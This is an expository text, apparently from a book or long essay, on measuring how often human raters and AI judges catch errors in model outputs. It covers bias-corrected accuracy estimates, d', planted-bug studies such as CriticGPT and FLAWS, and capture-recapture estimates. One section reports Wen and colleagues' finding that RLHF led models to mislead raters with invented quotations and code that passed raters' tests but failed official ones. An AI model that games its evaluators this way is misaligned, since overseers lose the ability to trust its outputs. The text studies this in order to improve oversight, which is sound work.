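The aim is to estimate a model's accuracy. The judge marks a very large number of outputs right or wrong, and experts mark n of the same kind. Simply averaging the judge's marks would carry over any bias, so the developer measures the bias on the n outputs that both have marked and subtracts it:

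estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (true mark − judge's mark) on the n outputs

A refined version gives the judge's marks more or less weight according to how informative they are. No unbiased method that sees only these marks can do better, and the largest possible benefit is

value of each true label ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. A value of 1 means that the judge adds nothing. If the share of outputs that the judge marks correctly is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own accuracy, then ρ² can't exceed one half. The limit is therefore 2. With 500 true labels, the developer gets at best the precision of 1,000, however many outputs the judge marks.

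High agreement doesn't remove the limit, because the judge would have to make far fewer errors than the model. Suppose a model gets 95% of 2,000 outputs right, and the judge marks 95% of both the right and the wrong outputs correctly. The judge flags 95 of the 100 wrong outputs, but also 95 of the 1,900 right ones, so half of the flags are false. With this judge, each true label is worth about 1.8 true labels used alone. If the model's and the judge's accuracy both rise to 99%, half of the flags are still false and the value is just under 2.

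Agreement can be high even when the judge's ratings are uninformative. A judge who approves a random 95% of this model's outputs without reading them agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time. The judge's approval rate equals the model's accuracy, but the developer can't know this without true labels. Both ρ and kappa are zero, which is a good reason to report more than raw agreement.

Skipping the correction is also risky. By the disagreement bound, a judge who agrees with the truth on 85% of outputs can misstate a model's accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction, so the order of two models is certain only if they differ by more than 30 points. Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models of mid-2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, as the answer key, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They also calculated the possible savings in true labels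 for several judges on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot tasks. Adding a judge to a set of true labels usually helped less than doubling the number of true labels would have. The exceptions were strong models judging much weaker ones.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the model, the maximum for this method of correction rises to 2/ε. In the opening example, the model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the rater marked 90 of those 100 answers correctly. She made 10 errors to the model's 20, so ε is one half, and her marks could make each true label worth up to four.

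## The share of planted errors that raters catch

Raters who look for a model's mistakes can't count the ones they miss, but an experimenter who inserts the mistakes knows where they all are and can measure the share a rater finds. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports that language models caught more planted bugs than the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. How much this result means depends on what else the models and contractors flagged and how the experimenters chose the bugs.

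### Detection, false alarms and d'

A detection rate, the share of errors that a rater flags, means little without her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags, because a rater who flags every output catches every error. Consider two invented raters:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are real, if half the outputs contain an error | 67% | 92% |
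| Share of flags that are real, if one output in ten contains an error | 18% | 57% |

Rater A catches more errors, but rater B is better at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. The last row shows how false alarms accumulate when errors are rare, as when a judge marks a very accurate model.

Even a checker that catches nearly all errors can raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested how well 12 language models checked medical physics calculations, half of which were correct and half of which contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. If only one calculation in a hundred were wrong, about four in five flags from a checker with exactly those rates would be false.

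A standard model from the psychology of perception combines the two rates. It assumes that each output makes the rater suspicious to some degree, and that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, with the same width but a higher average, for flawed ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d prime"). If d' is zero, the rater can't tell flawed outputs from correct ones.

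The rater also has a threshold, the amount of suspicion at which she flags an output. Lowering it raises both her detection rate and her false alarm rate but leaves d' unchanged. The formula is

d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lie. For rater A, d' is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For rater B it is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. B catches fewer errors only because she waits until she is nearly sure. If she lowered her threshold until she too had 40% false alarms, the model predicts that she would catch 95% of errors. If A raised hers until she had only 5% false alarms, she would catch 29%.

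For RLHF, d' is more useful than the detection rate. A rater who compares a flawed output with a correct one doesn't need a threshold, because she can pick the one she suspects less. The model predicts that she picks the correct output in a share Φ(d' / √2) of pairs, which is 78% for A and 91% for B. This share, q, determines how strongly her choices push a reward model towards the right answer.

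Raters' suspicion may not follow two bell curves of equal width, so these predictions are approximate. Measuring d' also takes many items. With 50 flawed and 50 correct outputs, the difference of 0.8 between the two raters has a standard error of about 0.44, so it could be due to chance.

Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking of reviewers by detection rate. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had two AI auditors each read the same Python functions eight times. A separate model had written the functions, and hidden tests had shown which were defective.

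| What counts as a flag | Auditor 1: defective / correct code flagged | Auditor 2: defective / correct code flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only findings serious enough to block the code | 30.0% / 16.0% | 3.6% / 3.3% |
| Any finding | 34.5% / 19.3% | 59.1% / 34.0% |

Both rows use the same readings. Auditor 2 graded most of its findings as minor, so it appears to catch almost none of the planted errors under the strict rule but catches far more than auditor 1 under the loose one.

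### Why experimenters plant errors

Researchers who plant 100 errors know the total, so they can calculate the share that reviewers catch. They can't do this with natural errors, meaning errors that nobody inserted, because if reviewers find 30, there may have been 40 in total or 300. Researchers also have a written description of each planted error, which makes the reviews easier to grade. McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

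The outputs without a planted error still need checking. When Dong read every flag that an auditor had raised on supposedly clean reports and datasets, some turned out to be real defects introduced by accident during construction. Such defects lower the measured scores of good raters most. If a tenth of the "correct" outputs contain an unnoticed error, rater B flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest, so her measured false alarm rate rises from 5% to 10.5%. Her measured d' falls from 1.9 to 1.5, while rater A's falls only from 1.1 to 1.0.

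A checker can also be right by accident when it flags an answer as wrong. Nusrat counts a planted error as detected if the checker calls the calculation wrong, and records separately whether it names the first wrong step. McAleese and colleagues count a bug as caught only if the written critique points it out. That test is harder, and it measures something closer to finding the error than to judging the answer.

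### The bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues took requests from OpenAI's RLHF data that ChatGPT had answered mostly in Python. They paid contractors to add a subtle bug to the code and describe it as if they had just found it in a code review. In the paper's example, ChatGPT's function makes n separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it so that all n entries refer to the same list. The code still runs, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them.

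The contractors then tested each bug on a critic, a language model that reads a request and an answer and comments on any problems. McAleese and colleagues asked them to replace any bug that the critic caught in all three of its attempts with a trickier one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The critic was first ChatGPT and later an early version of CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that the team was training with RLHF to write critiques.

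The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, which the study did not check. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task, which they did 4% of the time. The median review took about fifty minutes. The study is unusually relevant to the competence gap because it tested actual raters with reasonable time and tools.

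Contractors from the same pool graded the critiques, but never their own. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side, with a description of the planted bug but without the critics' identities. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each critique had pointed out the bug.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the catch rates in a bar chart but doesn't give exact figures. McAleese and colleagues say some people could surely outperform these models, but that the reviewers were representative of the contractors OpenAI used.

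The models' critiques also contained invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than the contractors' did, though CriticGPT's contained fewer than ChatGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the rate was higher than for contractors alone but lower than for CriticGPT alone.

The invented problems can't be turned into a false alarm rate, because all the code in the main comparison contained a known bug. Calculating that rate would require testing how often each reviewer reports a problem in correct code. Without it, d' can't be calculated for the humans or the models, and the models' lead in detection could come partly from a lower threshold for reporting problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They could also adjust CriticGPT's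 threshold with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques per answer and chose among them by predicted quality plus a bonus for each extra comment. A larger bonus produced more catches and more spurious claims.

Grades for whether a critique invents problems are also less reliable than grades for whether it catches the planted bug. A grader with a description of the bug can easily check whether the critique mentions it. But to decide that some other obscure complaint is false, she has to understand the code better than the critic does, which McAleese and colleagues warn contractors may struggle to do.

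### Why the contractors missed so much

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and gave three explanations for most of the shortfall. The most important was that contractors working alone made fewer comments, even with fifty minutes per item. Contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

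The order reflects the researchers' judgement rather than a measurement, but it matters for the competence gap because only the missing knowledge is clearly a lack of competence. A contractor who writes two comments where a model writes four may have noticed less, or may have noticed as much and mentioned only what she was sure of. Asking every reviewer for exactly four suspected problems, ranked by confidence, would help distinguish these two explanations.

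Instructions alone can change how many errors a reviewer finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed manuscripts with 145 verified errors. A prompt that told them to verify the content raised the detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. People might well respond similarly, so a comparison needs to give human raters and models the same instructions.

The critics' skill at naming bugs did not always help people choose the better answer. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues paired ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems, matching one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic did not significantly improve it. The critics also failed to find the bugs in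 these solutions.

### Answers that the first rater called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic over a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

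The 6% and 24% figures don't show that critiques made raters four times as good at finding problems, because they come from different selections of answers. The 6% describes answers that one rater had called flawless, whether or not a critic would have flagged them. The 24% describes only those that the critic had already flagged as suspicious, and a critic with any skill flags bad answers more often than good ones. A rater without critiques would probably have downgraded more than 6% of the flagged answers.

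The comparison also depends on how many answers the critic flagged. If it flagged a share f of the "flawless" answers, then assisted reviewers downgraded 0.24 × f of them. If f is 10%, they downgraded 2.4% of the answers, well below what an ordinary second rating of every answer would yield, but with a tenth of the reviewing work. If f is 50%, they downgraded 12%. The two methods downgrade the same share when f is 25%.

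Not every downgrade reflects a real error, either. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement of CriticGPT, reports that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that the model invented. To isolate the effect of the critiques, an experimenter could have reviewers grade the flagged answers, show the critiques to a random half of the reviewers, and have better-informed people check both groups' downgrades.

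### Which way the planted bugs bias the comparison

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones, using answers in which the original rater had pointed out a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. But the natural sample left out bugs that everybody missed, so planted bugs may be no harder to spot than natural bugs in general.

If the planted bugs are harder than those raters usually see, the study understates how much contractors catch in their normal work. Harder bugs can also widen the gap between two reviewers, since both will catch nearly all of the very easy ones. Severity probably helps the contractors, because a severe bug is more likely to make a program visibly fail, and the contractors could run the code while the critics could only read it.

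The size of an error strongly affects detection rates elsewhere too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which inserted errors into astrophysics and machine-learning papers, found that almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Most of the errors in Nusrat's main test were large. He estimates that a checker who did no calculation could catch 37% of them with 5% false alarms, which gives a d' of 1.3, higher than rater A's. In a separate test with a single omitted correction factor, three weaker models each accepted 16 to 18 of 20 faulty worksheets. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, did so even though it had applied the same correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations.

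Selecting bugs that a model has missed biases the comparison against models. For example, a model might catch a third of the candidate bugs 95% of the time, another third 60% of the time and the rest 25% of the time, for an average of 60%. If the experimenter keeps only bugs that the model misses at least once in three attempts, the chance of keeping a bug is 1 − p³, where p is the model's chance of catching it. That is 14% for the first group, 78% for the second and 98% for the third. The model's average on fresh attempts at the remaining bugs drops to 45%, while a person who catches half of each group stays at 50%. The filter therefore turns the model's 10-point lead into a 5-point deficit. In the OpenAI experiment, the models led despite a loosely enforced filter of this kind, which suggests that the comparison understates their lead.

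The test is probably easier for the contractors because people from the same pool wrote the bugs. Someone in the pool had to think of each bug and explain it, so the test contains no errors that the whole pool would fail to understand. Those errors matter most when a model knows more than its raters. Each bug is also in one place, whereas OpenAI notes in its announcement that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

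CriticGPT had an advantage on planted bugs because it had trained mostly on bugs planted in the same way. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on bugs that people had already caught. Part of that drop is expected, because the second set contained only bugs that people can catch. But the version of CriticGPT without the search procedure had also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had no such training and still caught more planted bugs than the contractors, so training on planted bugs can't explain the whole result.

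Some of these biases push in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown. The experiment is good evidence that OpenAI's raters in 2024 overlooked many bugs that a model of the time could point out. It is weaker evidence that the models were better than the raters at telling buggy code from correct code, because nobody measured how often the raters or the models would have objected to correct code.

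### OpenAI's later code reviewer

OpenAI's later work concentrated on making an AI reviewer that programmers would use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer trained as part of the company's Codex models, which can search a whole code repository and run the code. They deliberately gave up some detection for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that people ignore a tool that cries wolf. The reviewer should make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

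value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, reading a review comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worthwhile if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a style complaint that would save only 5 minutes, no probability is high enough. Trębacz and colleagues use a lower threshold for automated checks during training, where a false alarm doesn't waste a programmer's time and missing an error is the greater concern.

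Giving GPT-5 access to the repository and letting it run code made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Changing the threshold for flagging a problem can't do both, so GPT-5 got better at telling good code from bad, which is equivalent to a higher d'.

According to published deployment figures, the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments. For changes written by people, authors acted on 53% of the comments. The 46% and 53% figures are only rough estimates of how often the comments were right, because an author may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one. They don't measure how many errors the reviewer missed.

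Trębacz and colleagues measured how often a new AI reviewer detects known problems that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The test excludes bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, so the measured rate may be well above the share of all bugs that the new reviewer catches. They acknowledge that the test can't assess anything the new reviewer finds beyond the known problems. People judged the comments and wrote the code, but the study reports no detection rate for engineers reviewing without AI, so it doesn't update the 2024 comparison between people and models.

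### Errors inserted into scientific papers

The same gap exists in tests built from research papers. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS* from papers accepted at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrote passages so that one of a paper's main claims no longer held. The researchers discarded errors that the inserting model judged too easy, and then errors that a fresh copy of that model could find. After these and other filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's remained. The final benchmark has 713 papers with one inserted error each.

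Five models then searched the papers, and each could return up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. Its top-ranked passage matched the inserted error in 9.0% of papers, one of its top three did in 19.2%, and one of its full list did in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's full list included the error in 19.8% of papers. Wrong guesses carried no penalty beyond using up a place on the list, and GPT-5 typically returned nine passages to Gemini's four, so part of its lead comes from guessing more often. Newer models have since replaced all five.

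Filtering out easy errors again affected the share that models caught. All five models found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, found 28.3% of GPT-5's and 39.3% of Gemini's. GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or it may have been stricter in throwing out easy ones, and Xi and colleagues can't tell which. When they ranked the models, they left out each model's results on errors it had written.

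Xi and colleagues did not measure how many of the inserted errors people could find. Three graduate-level researchers helped check a sample of the errors and whether the automatic scoring recognised a match. In the sample, 90% of the errors inserted by Gemini and 97% of those inserted by GPT-5 were valid. The paper cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors, but those reviewers read different papers, so their scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5's. Even a human score on the same papers would need careful interpretation, because the experimenters had removed many of the errors that models find. If people found 45% of the remaining errors, their lead over GPT-5's 39.1% could partly reflect that removal.

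Litvak (2026) ran a smaller test with newer models, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*). The models caught nearly everything in his first set, so he replaced it with harder errors, many of them made by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

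Litvak did not test human reviewers or measure false alarms. The number of comments varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 without reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking made 227 and caught 52. Many of the other comments may be correct, since the original papers also had faults of their own.

Litvak also planted the same number of errors in each category. Real authors make some kinds of errors more often than others, and a different mix would change the scores. An experimenter could reweight the results by how common each kind of error is, but that would require counting natural errors, which planting was meant to avoid.

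*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares the paragraphs that human reviewers and AI systems commented on. The two groups mostly picked different paragraphs, which suggests that they could complement each other, but the comparison doesn't show which group finds more errors.

The time that human reviewing takes may be one reason for the gap. If a careful reading takes three hours, reviewing 100 altered and 100 unaltered papers once each takes 600 hours. The outputs that raters judge are usually much shorter. At ten minutes each, reviewing 200 of them would take about 33 hours and give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

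## The share of natural errors that raters catch

A rater's detection rate is harder to measure on natural errors than on planted ones, because the total includes errors that everybody missed:

detection rate = errors the rater flagged / (errors somebody found + errors nobody found)

Leaving out the last term makes raters look better than they are. Researchers can try to estimate it by checking every output against an independent source of truth, having a more careful reviewer go over the same outputs, or using the overlap between two reviewers' findings.

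### Checking every output against the truth

When a task has an answer key, researchers can identify every wrong output, including those that fooled every rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to measure how well people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Their models had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, but few other experiments have tested the same raters on natural errors from two versions of a model.

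One task used QuALITY, the story questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The rater saw the story and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough time to look up a few passages but not to read the story. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, and the rater had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on her own test inputs. The answer key counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, an average of 34.

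For the story questions, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and kept 35 after a training phase. They removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly computer science or electronic engineering students, and kept 10 after removing those who cheated or were careless. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Unscreened raters on flat pay would probably have caught fewer errors.

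The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on judgements of arguments about these stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

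| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The detection rate is 100% minus the acceptance rate, which the paper calls a "false positive rate" although it counts missed errors, not false alarms. Raters stated their confidence that an output was correct, and 50% or less counted as a rejection. This was generous to raters who admitted doubt, since even a rater who had no idea was credited with catching the error.

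After training with the task-specific reward, raters did worse than a coin toss.

These differences are too large to be noise. The acceptance rates changed by 18 to 24 points, and each comparison uses about 100 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 7 points. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes on the later outputs. They tried at least as hard on these outputs. On the stories they used the full three minutes both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

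Raters might simply have become more lenient. That would have lowered their false alarm rate as well as their detection rate, and the published figures allow a rough check. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, f the false alarm rate, and u the share of wrong outputs that raters accept. Then

wrong judgements = c × f + (1 − c) × u

approvals = c × (1 − f) + (1 − c) × u

Subtracting the second line from the first removes u and leaves c(2f − 1). If c stays the same,

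change in f = (change in wrong judgements − change in approvals) / 2c

Correctness barely changed during training, but approvals rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the Chatbot Arena reward and 14.3 in programming. With about half of the story answers correct, the false alarm rate rose by about 10 points with the task-specific reward and fell by about 2 with the Chatbot Arena reward. It hardly changed in programming. More lenient raters would have raised fewer false alarms, so leniency explains little of the drop in detection, and the raters had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

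Changes in the outputs may explain why. Before RLHF, when the model argued for a wrong answer, it might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it defended the same answer throughout and supported it with invented quotations or figures that sounded relevant. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after RLHF some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

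A detection rate therefore depends on both the rater and the outputs being rated. A developer who had tested the story raters on the earlier model would have measured a rate of 59%, which no longer applied after training with the task-specific reward. In the same comparison, the raters' judging accuracy on all outputs fell by about 16 points, though they knew no less than before. If an AI judge's accuracy had stayed constant, the judging gap would have grown by the same amount.

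### Faults in the training set-up

Other researchers who later tried to build on this experiment re-ran its published code and found serious faults in the training for the story questions. The model was given only 482 tokens (word fragments) of each story, about a tenth of its length, and the reward models were not given the story at all. In most cases the model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing. When the researchers repeated the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

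The critics then reran the Chatbot Arena reward experiment with a newer model that could read whole stories. They had the model reason before it answered, and they gave the story to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. Because they made these changes together, the truncated stories may not fully explain the difference. When they truncated the stories again in the new set-up, accuracy was much lower, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

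The original team replied that developers with less computing power often have to cut long texts. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics regard both the cut texts and the withheld story as faults that a developer would want to fix in a real system.

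This dispute doesn't affect the human measurements, because the rates at which people accepted these particular outputs, scored against a key, don't depend on how the model came to write them. It does greatly weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs, at least for the stories. The errors were also unusual because the model was arguing about a text it had mostly not read. A model that had read the story would make fewer errors and probably different ones, and the critics did not measure how many of those errors raters would catch.

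The programming result is less vulnerable to the criticism. A length limit in the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions the model saw. The critics did not repeat that training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for passing every official test, or for choosing the correct answer about a story. Correctness then improved, and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This supports the narrower conclusion that an imperfect reward can teach a model to write errors that raters miss.

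### Using a more careful reviewer

Most of what raters read has no answer key, so researchers usually have a reviewer with more time or knowledge look for errors, and count those as all the errors there are. A second ordinary rater isn't enough, because they may miss the same errors as the first. For example, when OpenAI had answers re-rated after a first rater had called them "flawless", nobody knew which errors both raters had missed.

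In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models, all since surpassed, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked whether each output contained a factual error, among other faults. The three researchers served as the careful reviewers and checked a subset of 300 outputs. The figures below exclude outputs in which the model refused to answer.

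| Style of output | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Crowdworkers' rate / researchers' rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. Hosking and colleagues observe that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers would have concluded that an assertive style made the models more accurate.

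The last column would be the crowdworkers' detection rate if the researchers had identified exactly the outputs with errors, the crowdworkers had flagged no correct outputs, and both rates were measured on the same outputs. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Some of the crowdworkers' flags were probably false. Earlier in the study, they marked more factual errors in outputs that the researchers had deliberately shown with the wrong prompt, even though a statement's truth doesn't depend on the prompt. If crowdworkers wrongly flagged 3% of the correct cautious outputs, those false flags would account for 2.6 of the 7.1 points, and the detection rate would fall from 57% to 36%. Any false flags on assertive outputs would put the detection rate for those outputs below 9%.

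The researchers could also have been wrong in either direction. If they missed errors that the crowdworkers missed too, the true detection rate is lower still. If only half of the errors they flagged were real, the rate doubles to 18%. They knew what the study was testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The researchers' percentages also rest on few outputs. The 24.6% is consistent with 14 of 57, which has a 95% interval of about 15% to 37%, so the ratio of the crowdworkers' rate to the researchers' could be between 6% and 15%. The crowdworkers' 2.2% can't be a share of those 57 outputs and seems to come from all of the roughly 300 assertive outputs. The exact figure of 9% is therefore not very reliable, but none of these corrections brings it close to one half.

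It is also the detection rate of a vote. About four people checked each output, and the researchers took the majority label, with a tie counting as half an error. If each person catches an error with probability p, independently of the others, a vote of four under this rule catches it with probability

3p² − 2p³

If a majority vote of four raters catches 9% of the errors, each rater alone catches about 18%. At that rate, at least one of the four would flag 56% of the errors. Voting removes false alarms, but it would also discard most of these correct flags because most raters miss the error.

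Lack of time probably limited the raters as much as lack of knowledge. Crowdworkers were told to use Google or Wikipedia, but they had to check two outputs for seven kinds of fault and earned £0.60 for the pair. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes. The experiment therefore measured what these raters catch in a hurry, which may be the right measure for judging their labels but is weak evidence of what they could catch with more time.

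The careful reviewer would not need to find every error if her findings were compared with the rater's error by error. Suppose she finds 50 errors and the rater had flagged 10 of them. The rater's detection rate is then 20%, even if the reviewer missed half of all the errors, provided that the errors she missed are as hard for the rater to catch as the ones she found.

### Estimating the total from overlap

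Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population must be small. According to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*, software engineers began using this method, called capture–recapture, in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

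Let one reviewer find n1 errors and another n2, with m errors on both lists. The share of the second reviewer's errors that the first also found, m / n2, estimates the first reviewer's detection rate. That rate is also n1 / N, where N is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

If Ann finds 24 errors, Ben finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. Ann's detection rate is then 60% and Ben's is 50%. Together they found 32 different errors, so an estimated 8 were missed by both.

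*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the formula from a two-by-two table. If the reviewers work independently, the number of errors both missed is the number only Ann found times the number only Ben found, divided by the number both found, or 12 × 8 / 12 = 8. The formula allows the reviewers to differ in skill but assumes that every error is equally easy to find.

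Real errors differ in difficulty. Suppose 40 out of 100 errors are easy to catch and 60 are hard, and each reviewer catches 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Errors | Each reviewer finds | Both find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Hard | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 15 |

The formula gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 errors when there are actually 100, so each reviewer's detection rate appears to be 50% instead of 30%. The reviewers found 45 errors between them, which leaves an estimated 15 undetected when the true number is 55.

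If both reviewers have the same chance of catching any given error, the size of this mistake depends on how much those chances vary from error to error:

estimated total = true total / (1 + CV²)

CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the errors' chances of detection divided by their average. In the example, the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so CV² is 0.67 and the estimate is 100 / 1.67 = 60. The apparent detection rate is too high by the same factor, 1.67.

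El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects each. In one set-up, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any of 10 easy defects and a 5% chance of finding any of 20 hard ones. An inspector would find 5.5 on average and share 2.1 with the other, which points to a total of about 15, half the true number. In about one inspection in ten, the two would have nothing in common, and the formula would divide by zero. A version by Chapman avoids this:

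N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

El-Emam and Laitenberger judged Chapman's estimator the best of the six in the simulation for deciding whether to inspect a document again. They point out that a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. If inspectors found 20 of 30 defects and the formula gives a total of 24, a manager who wants to catch at least 57% is still right to skip a second inspection. But an investigator who wants the detection rate would report 83% instead of 67%.

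False alarms raise the estimate instead, because two people's false alarms rarely coincide. If Ann and Ben each add six false reports, the estimate becomes 30 × 26 / 12 = 65 instead of 40. The estimate also rises when they describe the same error so differently that nobody recognises the match. Somebody therefore has to check the flags and the matches before using the formula.

Errors that neither reviewer could recognise are the biggest problem for measuring a competence gap. Adding 50 errors that require knowledge neither Ann nor Ben has would not change n1, n2 or m, so the estimate would stay the same. Two raters from the same pool probably lack much of the same knowledge, so the method is weakest on the errors where a more competent model would be most useful.

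Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. The ten-year review reports that most evaluations recommended a model in which errors can differ in difficulty. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the requirement that inspectors be independent. Testing such methods on natural errors is difficult because the true total is unknown. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) notes that earlier evaluations used documents with a known number of defects. It instead uses two inspections of real requirements documents from a student project.

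### Why errors that people found make a poor total

Investigators often have a list of errors that people have already found, but such a list can be far from complete, as *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) shows. *PROBE* took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Its list has 2,457 bugs that were already present at the start, although a manual check of 100 rejected 12. Coding agents based on ten recent models then searched the January versions for bugs.

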